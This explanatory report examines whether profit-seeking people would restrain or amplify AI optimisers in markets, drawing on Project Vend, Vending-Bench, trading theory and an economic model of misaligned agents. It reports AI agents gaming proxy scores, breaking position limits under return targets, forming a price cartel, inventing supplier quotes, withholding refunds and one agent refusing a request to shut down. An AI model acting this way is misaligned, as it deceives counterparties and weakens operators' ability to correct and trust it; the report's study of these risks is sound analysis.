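# Would profit-seeking people check an AI optimiser inside a market?

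## The question and the terms it needs

Firms now let AI systems set prices, order stock and place trades, and judge them by a number such as revenue or return. Many keep staff who can overrule the system. Other people buy from it, sell to it, work for it or trade against it, mostly to make money. Writers on AI risk worry about a system that keeps raising its number past the point where anyone benefits. A separate question is whether the people around such a system, acting for their own profit, would hold it back or push it further. The answer depends on who they are and what they stand to lose.

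Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a very small business that has most of the elements in this question. It was a shop in the AI company's San Francisco office, run by a version of its model Claude that staff nicknamed Claudius. When the trial began, Anthropic explained that the agent had to keep up the inventory, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the instruction that set its score, which was "to generate profits" by stocking popular products. In the first phase the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

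For the second phase, the company added better tools, newer models and a second AI agent as chief executive, which set sales targets for Claudius. The chief executive was meant to fix several faults, including frequent discounts, and these fell by about 80 per cent. But it also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which gave up all of the revenue from a sale, while a discount gave up only some of it. The shop did start to make money, though Anthropic thought this might have happened in spite of the chief executive.

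People could overrule the agents in two ways. The first was as a *human in the loop*, who must approve an action before it happens. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. The second was as a *human on the loop*, who watches the system and can stop it, though it doesn't wait for approval before acting. When an engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead at $0.65 a pound until another member of staff pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

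The difference matters most in fast trading. Some trading programs place orders within thousandths of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one, so a firm that uses them can at best have people on the loop. Speakers at a Bloomberg event in 2026 still stressed keeping a human in the loop, and Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, asked how long that would last. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, reported that human traders expect to stay in work for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents.

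### Optimisers, proxies and Goodhart's law

An *optimiser* is any process that keeps selecting actions which raise some score, whether or not it has anything like a mind. O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* recounts the writer Charlie Stross's argument that modern corporations are already optimisers, since they maximise their stock price without regard to other costs. The title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips decides that humans are inessential.

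A *proxy* is the measurable score that the system pursues in place of what people want from it. Proxies usually come from ordinary management. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) traces misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what people intend) in language models to a standard business instruction to pursue profit. There was no hostile prompt, and nobody had tampered with the training.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern 1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities.

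To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a shop sells one product, which costs it $6 apiece. At $9 it sells ten a week, and every dollar off the price brings ten more sales. The owner wants profit but scores the pricing system on revenue.

| Price | Weekly sales | Revenue (the proxy) | Profit (the goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 10 | $90 | $30 |
| $8 | 20 | $160 | $40 |
| $7 | 30 | $210 | $30 |
| $6 | 40 | $240 | $0 |
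| $5 | 50 | $250 | −$50 |

The cut from $9 to $8 raises both revenue and profit, so an owner who looked only at those two weeks would think revenue a good guide to profit. Below $8, further cuts raise revenue but lower profit. The system keeps cutting the price until it reaches $5, where revenue peaks, and the last $10 of revenue costs the owner $50 of profit. The system is working correctly, because the owner asked it to maximise revenue.

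Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state that a positive correlation between proxy and goal does not establish that the highest-scoring action is the best one. They also prove that if score and goal never differ by more than some amount ε, whatever the system does, choosing by score loses at most 2ε. This is because the top-scoring action can look better than it is by at most ε, and the best action can look worse than it is by at most ε. The guarantee holds only if the bound covers every available action. In the invented shop, revenue exceeds profit by $60 at the highest price and by $300 at the lowest, so an owner who tested the measure at high prices would badly underestimate the error at low ones.

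The amount of damage depends on the kind of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. With a long tail, very large gaps are rare but still common enough to matter, and a hard search for the highest score is likely to land on them. The table shows a case of harm, because at $5 the owner would do better to shut the shop.

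*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, following earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- *Regressional*: proxy and goal correlate imperfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: optimisation pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, often with little warning. The shop's price cuts are of this kind.
- *Causal*: acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal, or raises the proxy and leaves the goal where it was.
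- *Adversarial*: other people adapt to the measure and exploit it.

Many people in a market have a reason to do the last of these. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) adds that interacting agents can run into one another's errors by accident as well as exploit them on purpose. Claudius faced deliberate exploitation when employees tried to buy gold bars from it below the market price.

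A *runaway* is pursuit of the proxy that keeps growing after it has stopped serving the people affected. A bad price in one shop is far from that, because revenue tops out at $250 and the price cuts end. If the same system could open branches, each one would add $250 of revenue and lose $50 a week. Ten branches would bring in $2,500 and lose $500, and an eleventh would still raise the score. Most recorded cases of AI systems gaming a score stop well short of this, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes them as typically benign. At the other extreme, *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) discusses an "extinction-level" version of Goodhart's law.

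But the ten branches could keep going only if somebody covered the $500 a week, leased the premises and delivered the goods.

### Where the question came from

The role of profit-seeking people came up on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. A contributor there called the paper-clip machine a popular but unrealistic example, and suggested looking for applications that are likely to use the most advanced AI and are especially prone to go wrong. The contributor singled out algorithmic trading. Wellman (2016) had described that worry more precisely in a set of slides on an AI that looks for arbitrage, the profit from buying something in one place and selling it for more in another. Wellman ranked the AI's possible strategies by how aggressive they were. It might set off market movements to widen the price gaps it profits from, for instance by spoofing, which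 means placing orders it intends to cancel. It might create new gaps, through new financial instruments or by deliberately fragmenting a market. The most aggressive strategy was malicious subversion of the market.

In a reply on the forum, one commenter argued that trading was not especially lucrative for a very capable agent, because the best trades come from founding a company around a world-changing product. The commenter also thought that high-frequency trading left no time for heavy machine learning, and that slower trading would pit the system against human traders, who are among the best forecasters. Another commenter responded that a learning system could work slowly in the background, designing and tuning the fast programs that do the trading.

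Someone then quoted a scenario in which self-interested people make the AI grow, whereas the equally self-interested human traders in the first picture stand in its way. The core of this AI is "pretty dumb" and does not improve itself. It works as a kind of economic system, and outsiders who use it as a trading platform do the parts of its problem-solving that need intelligence, because they profit from doing so. A commenter immediately thought of Bitcoin.

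### Four roles

Both pictures can be right, because people have different roles in relation to the system. A *counterparty* is on the other side of its trades. The engineer who wanted the onion contract was a counterparty. The agents proposed that the shop pay the engineer the difference if onions rose above the agreed price, and that the engineer pay the shop if they fell below it. An *operator* runs the system and can change it or switch it off, as Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs could with Claudius. A *customer* supplies the score through purchases, clicks or ratings.

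A *supplier* provides the system with labour, equipment or other resources for payment. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Andon Labs has since opened a San Francisco store, Andon Market, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. Luna also hired two full-time workers for the shop floor. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, and that its co-founder Lukas Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers".

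One person can hold two roles. Claudius's customers worked for its operator, which may be why a colleague bothered to mention the onion law.

A person in any of these positions can *check* the system, by reducing its pursuit of the proxy, or *amplify* it, by increasing that pursuit. They can do either without having any view about AI. For example, the employees who wanted cheap tungsten were having fun, but they still reduced the shop's profits.

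### When a person would step in

This report uses a simple illustrative rule of its own to compare the roles. Let G be what a person gains if the system continues, L the total harm it will do, and s the share of that harm that falls on this person. They end up with G − sL if they let the system run and zero if they stop it, so once they have noticed the problem, they stop the system if sL is greater than G.

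Watching also has a cost, m. Let p be the chance that someone who watches will notice in time. Watching brings that person an expected gain of p(sL − G) before subtracting m, so they watch only if this gain is greater than m.

Suppose the system does L = 100 of harm and gives a person who could stop it a gain of G = 6. If they bear 5 per cent of the harm, they lose 5 and gain 6, so they let it run. If they bear 10 per cent, they lose 10 and gain 6, so they stop it. The break-even share is G divided by L, here 6 per cent. But a person who bears 10 per cent may never reach that decision, because they may not watch the system. Stopping it saves them only 4, so with p = 0.5 watching is worth at most 2, and they will not watch if it costs 3.

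Growth does not settle whether people will check the system. If G and L both become ten times as large, the break-even share is still 6 per cent. The person at 10 per cent can now justify spending up to 20 on watching, which makes a check more likely. But the person at 5 per cent now comes out 10 ahead instead of 1, and so has more reason to protect the system from anyone who wants to stop it.

Much therefore depends on s, which is often small in markets. An *externality* is economists' term for harm that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not enter its price. The share can be small inside a firm too. Suppose the invented shop's manager gets a bonus of 2 per cent of revenue. The manager collects $3.20 a week at the price that suits the owner and $5 at the price that ruins the shop, and bears none of the loss. The owner, who bears all of it, would stop the system on seeing the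 accounts.

The rule leaves out conscience and the law, and it assumes that the stop button works and costs nothing to press. It also treats p as known, though a firm may have little idea of it. Neural networks can misclassify an image after a change too small for people to see. In the Bank of England speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices could likewise switch a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell".

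Experiments with AI agents give some reason to think that p can be low. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, simulated economic jobs. One job was to manage a portfolio under a position limit, a cap on how much may go into a risky asset. No model complied when a user asked it outright to break the cap. When the models had only a return target to meet, two of them broke the cap in 92 and 94 per cent of their actions, and two more did so in over 30 per cent. An operator who tested these models only by asking them to break the cap would have missed these breaches.

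In a longer trial of 30 periods, Ling and colleagues raised the return target every ten periods. All eight models kept to the rules for the first ten. In the next ten, the average violation rate was 87.5 per cent, and seven of the eight models reached 90 per cent or more. When the target stayed the same, none of them broke the rules. Some of the abruptness comes from the design, since the target itself moved in steps, though real firms also reset their targets by the quarter or the year. Someone watching for a slow rise in violations would have noticed only after the jump. Comparing every trade with the cap would have caught the first breach, but it takes more work.

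## Traders who bet against the system

One commenter on LessWrong expected a trading AI to face human traders, who are among the best forecasters. Economists have an old argument for why such opponents would restrain it. If a system keeps buying an asset worth 100 and pushes its price to 120, anyone who owns the asset can sell it to the system for 20 more than it is worth, even without knowing that the buyer is an AI. These sales bring the price back down and leave the system poorer.

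Traders who bet against the system are the strongest case for a human check, because they have a reason to act even when they bear none of the harm. An owner or a manager stops a system only if enough of the damage falls on them. Traders profit from correcting the price, and they profit more the further it is from the asset's value.

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this argument in a 1953 essay on exchange rates. *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1987) quotes the main passage, in which Friedman argued that speculators can generally destabilise a price only if, on average, they buy when it is high and sell when it is low, and people who do that lose money. He allowed that professionals might profit while "a changing body of amateurs regularly lost larger sums", but presumed this was not the usual case.

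A system that bought at 120 and sold at 100 would lose 20 each time. If it started with 1,000 and traded one unit at a time, it would have 100 left after 45 trades, too little to buy another unit, so it would have to stop trading even if nobody shut it down.

Competition seems to remove some of the easy profits from AI trading. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which GPT-4 predicted stock returns from news about individual firms. Returns became less predictable in this way as more people adopted language models.

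### Buying ahead of the trend

Friedman's argument assumes that a trader who spots an overpriced asset will sell it. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 1990) describes a market in which the trader can profit by buying instead. Some investors in this market follow trends, buying after a price has risen and selling after it has fallen. Speculators who know this buy first, which raises the price and attracts the trend-followers.

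Arnold and Brunner (2012), in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, set out a simplified version with trend-followers, informed speculators, and passive investors who hear the news later. Suppose good news raises the value of an asset from 80 to 100. The speculators hear the news at date 1 and the passive investors at date 2, the last chance to trade before the asset pays out. Informed investors sell one unit for every 1 by which the price exceeds the value. Trend-followers buy half a unit for every 1 by which the price has just risen.

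Without speculators, the price stays at 80 on date 1 and goes to 100 on date 2. The trend-followers have seen no rise, so they buy nothing.

With speculators, the price jumps to 120 on date 1. The trend-followers see a rise of 40 and want 20 units on date 2. To supply them, the other investors must sell short, which means selling borrowed units they must replace later. The final payout is still uncertain, so they demand 20 above value for the risk. The speculators foresee the price of 120 and bid the asset up to it one date early.

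More generally, if news adds N to the value, the price rises by N × a/(a − b). Here a is how strongly informed investors react to a gap between price and value, and b is how strongly trend-followers react to a price rise. In the example, a is 1 and b is 0.5, so the price rises by twice as much as the value. As b approaches a, the overshoot grows without limit.

Arnold and Brunner then add one more trading date, and the result reverses. The trend-followers still buy on date 2, but they respond only to the latest price change, so they drop out by date 3. The speculators can sell to them on date 2 and buy back on date 3 at a price they already know. Because this trade carries no risk, they demand no premium, and the price stays at 100. Without speculators, the same market overshoots to 110, because the price rises late and the trend-followers buy on the last date. Informed speculators therefore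 restrain the price when they have time to close their bets safely.

An optimiser that buys more whenever its own purchases have raised the price is a trend-follower. Traders who work out its rule may profit most by buying before it does. If the optimiser's proxy is the market value of its holdings, these traders' purchases amplify its buying.

### Running out of money first

Suppose a trader with 25 of capital bets against the system by selling one unit short at 120. If the price falls to 100, the trader buys the unit back and keeps 20. But if the system goes on buying and the price reaches 145, replacing the borrowed unit takes all of the 120 from the sale plus the 25 of capital. The lender now wants the unit back, so the trader must buy it and is left with nothing.

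That purchase raises the price further. If the price reaches 150, a second trader who sold at 120 and has 30 of capital has to buy as well.

Both traders were right about the value, but the first breaks even on average only if the price reaches 100 before 145 at least 56 per cent of the time (25 divided by 45). With more capital, a trader could hold the position longer, but a system with a larger budget could still outlast them.

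Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that professional traders have an additional problem because they manage other people's money. As Brunnermeier and Nagel summarise the argument in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), temporary losses lead clients to withdraw. Suppose clients supplied 15 of the trader's 25. At a price of 130, the trader has lost 10 and has 15 left, of which 9 belongs to the clients. If they withdraw it, the remaining 6 runs out when the price reaches 136 instead of 145. The clients leave when the bet has become more attractive, since the price is now 30 above value. Other research that Brunnermeier and Nagel cite found that clients do withdraw money from badly performing mutual funds, and from hedge funds too, even though hedge fund contracts are designed to prevent this.

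The system could deter bets against it without pushing the price in one direction. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) showed in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* that the unpredictability of "noise traders", people who trade on beliefs that have no basis, is enough to deter others from betting against them. In their 1987 version of the model, two assets pay the same certain dividend, but only one is in fixed supply. Its price depends on the mood of the noise traders who will be in the market next period, so an investor who must sell by then can lose money even though the dividend never changes.

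The same model undermines Friedman's claim that the market drives out people who trade on mistakes. Rational investors avoid the risky asset unless it is cheap enough to compensate them for the risk. Optimistic noise traders hold more of it, so they can earn higher average returns than rational investors, though they also take more risk. An erratic trading system could survive in the same way.

Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) added that traders struggle to time their bets, a problem Brunnermeier and Nagel also describe. No single trader can bring down a large market. The biggest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion of capital, while in 1999 the stocks on Nasdaq, the US exchange where many technology firms list, were worth over $5 trillion. So a correction needs many sellers at once, and each is unsure when the others will act.

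Suppose an asset priced at 120 will rise to 130 if the other traders wait another month, and fall to 100 if they sell now. Holding it gains 10 or loses 20, so a trader expects to profit if the chance that the others wait is above two-thirds. Every trader may therefore know that the asset is worth only 100 and still want to own it. Traders who hold it for this reason make the bubble larger, whereas Shleifer and Vishny's traders push the price towards its true value, though they sell too little to correct it fully.

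### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

Brunnermeier and Nagel studied how hedge funds traded as technology shares soared in the two years before March 2000. Hedge funds are private investment funds, run by sophisticated traders, that can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. To avoid picking only funds that later did well, they took their list of managers from sources published before 1998. They found 71 of these managers in the filings that large investors must make to the US regulator, and kept 53 after removing firms that mostly did other business. The filings listed each manager's larger US shareholdings for every quarter from 1998 to 2000.

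They used the fifth of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales to represent the bubble. This group's value quadrupled in about two years, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of 2000.

These companies made up a larger share of the hedge funds' stock portfolios than of the whole stock market, and the gap was widest in September 1999, about six months before prices peaked. The filings leave out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also examined the funds' returns and found that bets on falling prices had not cancelled out these holdings.

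The funds also tended to sell a stock before it collapsed and move into others that were still rising. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5 per cent a quarter, or roughly 19 per cent over a year at that rate. They had no such advantage in other sectors, which makes it hard to argue that they failed to notice the bubble. Tiger Management, the large manager with the least exposure to technology, closed before the bubble burst.

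This is only one episode, and Brunnermeier and Nagel call their analysis mainly descriptive. But the episode shows that skilled people with money and the ability to sell short may choose to join in.

Traders who ride a bubble can still partly check the system, because they can drain its funds without correcting the price. If they push the asset to 145 and then sell it to the system, they take 45 from it on each unit instead of 20, so the system loses more, but later. This happens only if the system is left holding the asset. A system that sold in time, as the hedge funds did, would pass the loss to less skilled investors. The system's operator might also misread its position in the meantime. If the system holds 100 units and values them at the market price, it reports 14,500 for assets worth 10,000.

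### Claudius and its customers

People who deal with a shopkeeping AI have a simpler way to profit from its mistakes. Anthropic told its shopkeeper, Claudius, that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and customers could bargain with it over the office messaging system. Claudius gave employees a 25 per cent discount until one pointed out that they made up 99 per cent of its customers. It then announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but Anthropic reports that it was offering them again within days. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius stocked up on metal cubes, which it sold at a loss.

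Claudius also lost some income without anyone exploiting it. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven such machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and $14,000 of sales. None had made a meaningful profit. In the worst case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 declared a "Happy Hour" and offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent agreed to give $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Someone else ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By the agent's own count, it had promised goods costing $493,345 in return for $40.

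Those customers would have ruined an independent shop. But after someone questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled Happy Hour orders. An operator who can undo bad trades protects the system from the losses that Friedman's argument relies on. Andon Labs also found that reminders about profit, from its own staff or from well-meaning customers, offset some of the exploitative requests. The well-meaning customers strengthened the agent's pursuit of its proxy, which in this case was what its owner wanted.

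In the second phase, Anthropic closed off several ways to take advantage of Claudius. The agent could always see what it had paid for an item, and it could collect money before placing an order. It also had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them. Anthropic credits this procedure with much of the improvement, and says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The staff had, in effect, shown the company what to fix. Exploitation by customers tends to become less effective as a check if the operator learns from it.

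Employees also lost interest in tricking the shop once the novelty wore off, so Anthropic gave *Wall Street Journal* reporters control of both the old and the new versions. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. Defences that had held up against employees failed against reporters who were keen to break them. Neither group was trading for a living, and a shop with more valuable stock would attract more determined customers.

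### Whether people can still exploit better agents

Trials in 2026 suggest that tricking these agents has become harder, though it still often works. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June that he doubted humans could do much better than the machine in Anthropic's office. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break Vendo, another of the company's agents. Vendo rejected a hotel letter that one journalist had forged with Claude, and it refused to shut itself down and hand control to a person. Refusing to shut down is a sensible defence against pranksters, but it would be a serious fault if the request came from the operator.

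The number of requests did cause trouble. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event.

A larger trial in November tested AI shoppers. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that in 6,156 shopping runs by nine models, the agents bought an obviously fake deal 37 per cent of the time. Claude Opus never bought it. So a swindler can still make money from many agents now in use. Crude tricks already fail against the most careful ones, though a subtler fraud might work.

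The more capable agents can also take advantage of others. Andon Labs runs a simulated version of the vending business, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model manages a machine for a simulated year, deals with adversarial suppliers and customers who want refunds, and is scored on its final bank balance. In a competitive variant, several agents run machines at the same location. Futurism reported in February that Claude had organised a price cartel, deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers, and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

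Claude Opus 5 went further in some respects. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that the model invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs of the competitive version. These simulated customers had trouble getting back what the agent owed them, whereas customers in Project Vend had taken money from an agent that was too eager to please.

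The trend has not been steady. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found Opus 4.8 better behaved than its predecessors but worse at making money, with poor resistance to adversarial agents among its weaknesses. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had moved back towards the deception of earlier models. These results all come from simulations, where no real supplier could phone a competitor to check a quote or refuse to deal with the agent again. They are still evidence against relying on counterparties, because a model that scores well under these rules has learned to outwit them.

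People may also fail to notice when they are losing. Chen and colleagues describe Project Deal, in which AI agents traded goods on behalf of people. An agent using the smaller model Claude Haiku sold a bike for $38, and one using Opus sold the same bike for $65. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale. Someone who doesn't know they got a bad price has no reason to bargain harder or go elsewhere, so the chance of noticing, p, may fall as the agent on the other side improves.

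An AI agent that nobody can trick may still run out of money. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) likened Andon Market, which is run by Luna, to any other boutique with mediocre home decor. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. Luna had received $100,000 to run the shop five months earlier, and about $60,000 was left. Few people wanted what Luna stocked, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

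## What market prices do to a misaligned system

Traders and customers can take advantage of a faulty system only if they notice its mistakes, but prices can respond even when nobody does. When a system wastes resources, firms change how many workers they want to hire and how much they have available to sell, so wages and prices move. These changes can make the waste more expensive even as the system itself measures cost.

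*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models this effect mathematically. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, finds that prices push a misaligned AI towards useful work, but less strongly if the AI's behaviour also makes an economy-wide disaster more likely.

The model has many identical firms, each with a fixed amount of AI capacity, A, such as computing time. An AI agent divides this capacity between useful work, a, and diversion, b, so that a + b = A. Diversion raises the agent's proxy score but earns the firm nothing. For example, a coding agent might work on passing its performance tests without delivering the software the firm needs. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot control how it uses the capacity. After the agent divides the capacity, the owner hires workers and the firm produces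 output. An event called a *common loss* may then destroy part of every firm's output.

The agent values its firm's expected profit as well as its score. The score is ψ log(1 + b/b₀), so each extra unit of diversion adds less to it than the one before. An agent that diverts anything does so until one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it adds to the score:

m(X) × Π′(a) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

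- Π′(a) is the marginal profit, meaning the extra profit from one more unit of useful AI work, before any common loss.
- X is the total amount that all the agents divert.
- m(X) is the share of profit that firms expect to keep. If a common loss has probability q and leaves a fraction ρ of output, then m = 1 − q + ρq.
- ψ is the weight that the agent gives to its proxy score.
- b₀ sets how quickly the reward for diversion fades. When it is small, the first units diverted are worth much more than later ones.

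If the left side is at least as large as the right when b is zero, the agent diverts nothing. An agent can therefore have a misaligned objective without acting on it.

### Lower wages as a check

If all the agents divert more of their capacity, workers have less useful AI to support them and produce less, so firms want fewer workers at the old wage. The model fixes the supply of labour, so the wage falls until firms will employ everyone again. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. This raises Π′(a), so diversion costs the agent more.

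An example with invented numbers shows the size of this effect. Suppose 1 per cent more labour raises output by 0.4 per cent, and 1 per cent more useful AI work raises it by 0.5 per cent. Let A = 1, b₀ = 0.1 and ψ = 0.2, and choose the units so that output is 1 when the agents divert nothing. The marginal profit is then 0.5, while the first bit of diversion is worth 0.2/0.1 = 2 to the agent, so it diverts some capacity.

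If the wage stayed at its starting level, the marginal profit would be 0.5 × a^(−1/6), and the two sides of the condition would balance at b = 0.28. When the wage adjusts, the marginal profit is 0.5 × a^(−1/2), which rises faster as useful work becomes scarce, and the two sides balance at b = 0.25. The table also includes cases where firms expect to lose part of their profits. Wages and output are indexed to 100 at zero diversion and measured before any common loss.

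| Case | Share of profit kept (m) | Capacity diverted (b) | Wage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage held at its starting level | 1 | 0.28 | 100 | 76 |
| Wage adjusts | 1 | 0.25 | 87 | 87 |
| Wage adjusts | 0.8 | 0.31 | 83 | 83 |
| Wage adjusts | 0.5 | 0.48 | 72 | 72 |

The fall in wages reduces diversion by about 11 per cent. This is a fairly weak check, since the agents still waste a quarter of the capacity. It also costs workers 13 per cent of their pay, though they have no say in what the agents do. Owners' profits fall by the same proportion.

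### How a common loss weakens the check

The third row, with m = 0.8, could describe a 40 per cent chance of losing half of all output. This risk makes useful work worth less to the agent without changing the value of the agent's score. A coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a later disaster wipes out the income from its software. In this illustration, an expected loss of about 10 per cent of profits cancels the effect of lower wages and brings diversion back to 0.28.

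The table takes m as given, but in the full model diversion reduces m. The probability of a common loss is q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how strongly diversion adds to the risk. Pinter reasons that diversion adds to it because an agent's unauthorised actions can damage systems outside its own firm, and because a disruption at one firm can spread to others through shared systems. To show how far disruption can spread, Pinter cites research that detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals after one faulty software update from CrowdStrike, a security company.

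Each agent is too small to change the total risk noticeably, so it ignores its own contribution. This is an ordinary externality, because almost all the extra risk from one agent's diversion falls on other firms. Together, though, the agents can set off a feedback loop in which more diversion makes a common loss more likely, firms expect to keep less of their profit, and the agents have even less reason to do useful work.

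This feedback exists only because a common loss reduces profits more than it reduces the proxy score. If it reduced both in the same proportion, m would cancel from both sides of the condition, and diversion in the illustration would stay at 0.25 however likely the disaster was. So it would help to score an AI system on something that loses value in the same disasters that hurt people.

### Two outcomes from the same conditions

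The feedback can be strong enough to produce several possible outcomes in the same economy. Pinter gives an example in which a common loss would destroy 99 per cent of output, and two different expectations about diversion would each prove correct. If the agents expect little diversion, they expect firms to keep most of their profits, so they divert only about 3 per cent of capacity, and the probability of a common loss is about 14 per cent. If they expect a lot of diversion, useful work hardly seems worth doing, so they divert about 87 per cent, and the loss is almost certain.

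There is also a middle outcome at about 35 per cent, but it is unstable. If the agents keep revising their expectations to match the diversion those expectations produce, any small departure from it grows until they reach one of the other two outcomes.

The agents in this example have ψ = 0.023. If ψ rose by a little over 18 per cent, the low-diversion outcome would disappear and only the high-diversion one would remain. So a small change in what the agents value could cause a very large change in what they do.

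Several outcomes are possible only if diversion adds enough to the risk. Pinter proves that there is only one outcome whenever ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) is less than 4(1 − γ), where γ is the percentage increase in output from 1 per cent more useful AI work.

### Too much AI, or too little

Firm owners also decide how much AI capacity to buy. They foresee that their own agents will divert some of it, but each owner takes wages and the risk of a common loss as given. In the single-industry model, they therefore buy too much whenever agents divert some capacity and the feedback is not strong enough to feed on itself.

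Part of the reason is that when every firm expands, competition for workers pushes up wages, which now encourages diversion by making useful AI work less profitable. The extra diversion makes a common loss more likely, which directly reduces people's expected income and gives the agents another reason to divert. An owner who buys one more unit ignores these effects because one firm's purchase barely changes them. In one numerical example, owners install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people.

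With two industries, owners can instead buy too little AI in one of them. Suppose consumers need software and devices together. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. Its price rises, so the agents at software firms put more of their existing capacity into useful work. This gain can outweigh any extra diversion at the device makers.

Pinter works through a case in which agents divert 61 per cent of capacity in one industry and 0.25 per cent in the other. Adding capacity to the first industry raises total diversion and makes people worse off, while adding it to the second has the opposite effects. A small tax on AI capacity would help in the first industry, do harm in the second, and help overall if applied to both.

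People can benefit even when total diversion does not fall. Pinter repeated the calculation with 27 combinations of proxy weights. Expanding the second industry made people better off in 25 of them, but it reduced total diversion in only 14 of those. In the other 11, the gain in production was worth more than the added risk. Device makers' expansion also no longer reduces total diversion if buyers can replace software with devices easily enough.

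These arguments concern small changes near particular outcomes, and Pinter says that setting real taxes would require precise estimates for each industry. They still show that a regulator could make matters worse by taxing all AI capacity as if it had the same effect everywhere.

A disaster can restore some discipline for a while. In a version where households save to buy AI capacity, a common loss that destroys 20 per cent of income leaves them with 20 per cent less capacity in the next period. Useful AI work is then scarcer and pays better, and the probability of another loss falls from 4.88 to 2.97 per cent. The risk rises again as households gradually rebuild their capacity.

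### Paying to verify the agent's work

Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for a coding agent to get credit for software that does not work. In the model, this reduces ψ. Pinter finds that firms may spend too much on verification. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each owner gains less than expected. Without the risk of a common loss, people would be slightly better off if all firms spent a little less on verification.

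With such a risk, verification also protects other firms, and this benefit may or may not be larger than the wage effect. The improvement is clearer if all firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification. At a fixed level of risk, better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful work stays about the same while diversion falls. The lower risk then encourages agents to do more useful work. No single owner has a reason to make this change, because each has already chosen the most profitable mix for its own firm.

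Competition looks worse for safety in a model of the race to develop AI. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that as more firms enter the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. The results differ because the racing firms expect enormous rewards for being first, while Pinter's owners want useful work from agents they already have, and verification helps them get it.

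### One controller for many firms

The analysis so far assumes that each agent is too small to influence wages. But many firms may use the same outside provider, whose system could direct all of their agents together. That system would take into account that diversion lowers the wages its client firms pay. The smaller wage bill would offset part of the profit lost by diverting, so the system would have more reason to divert than a single small agent has.

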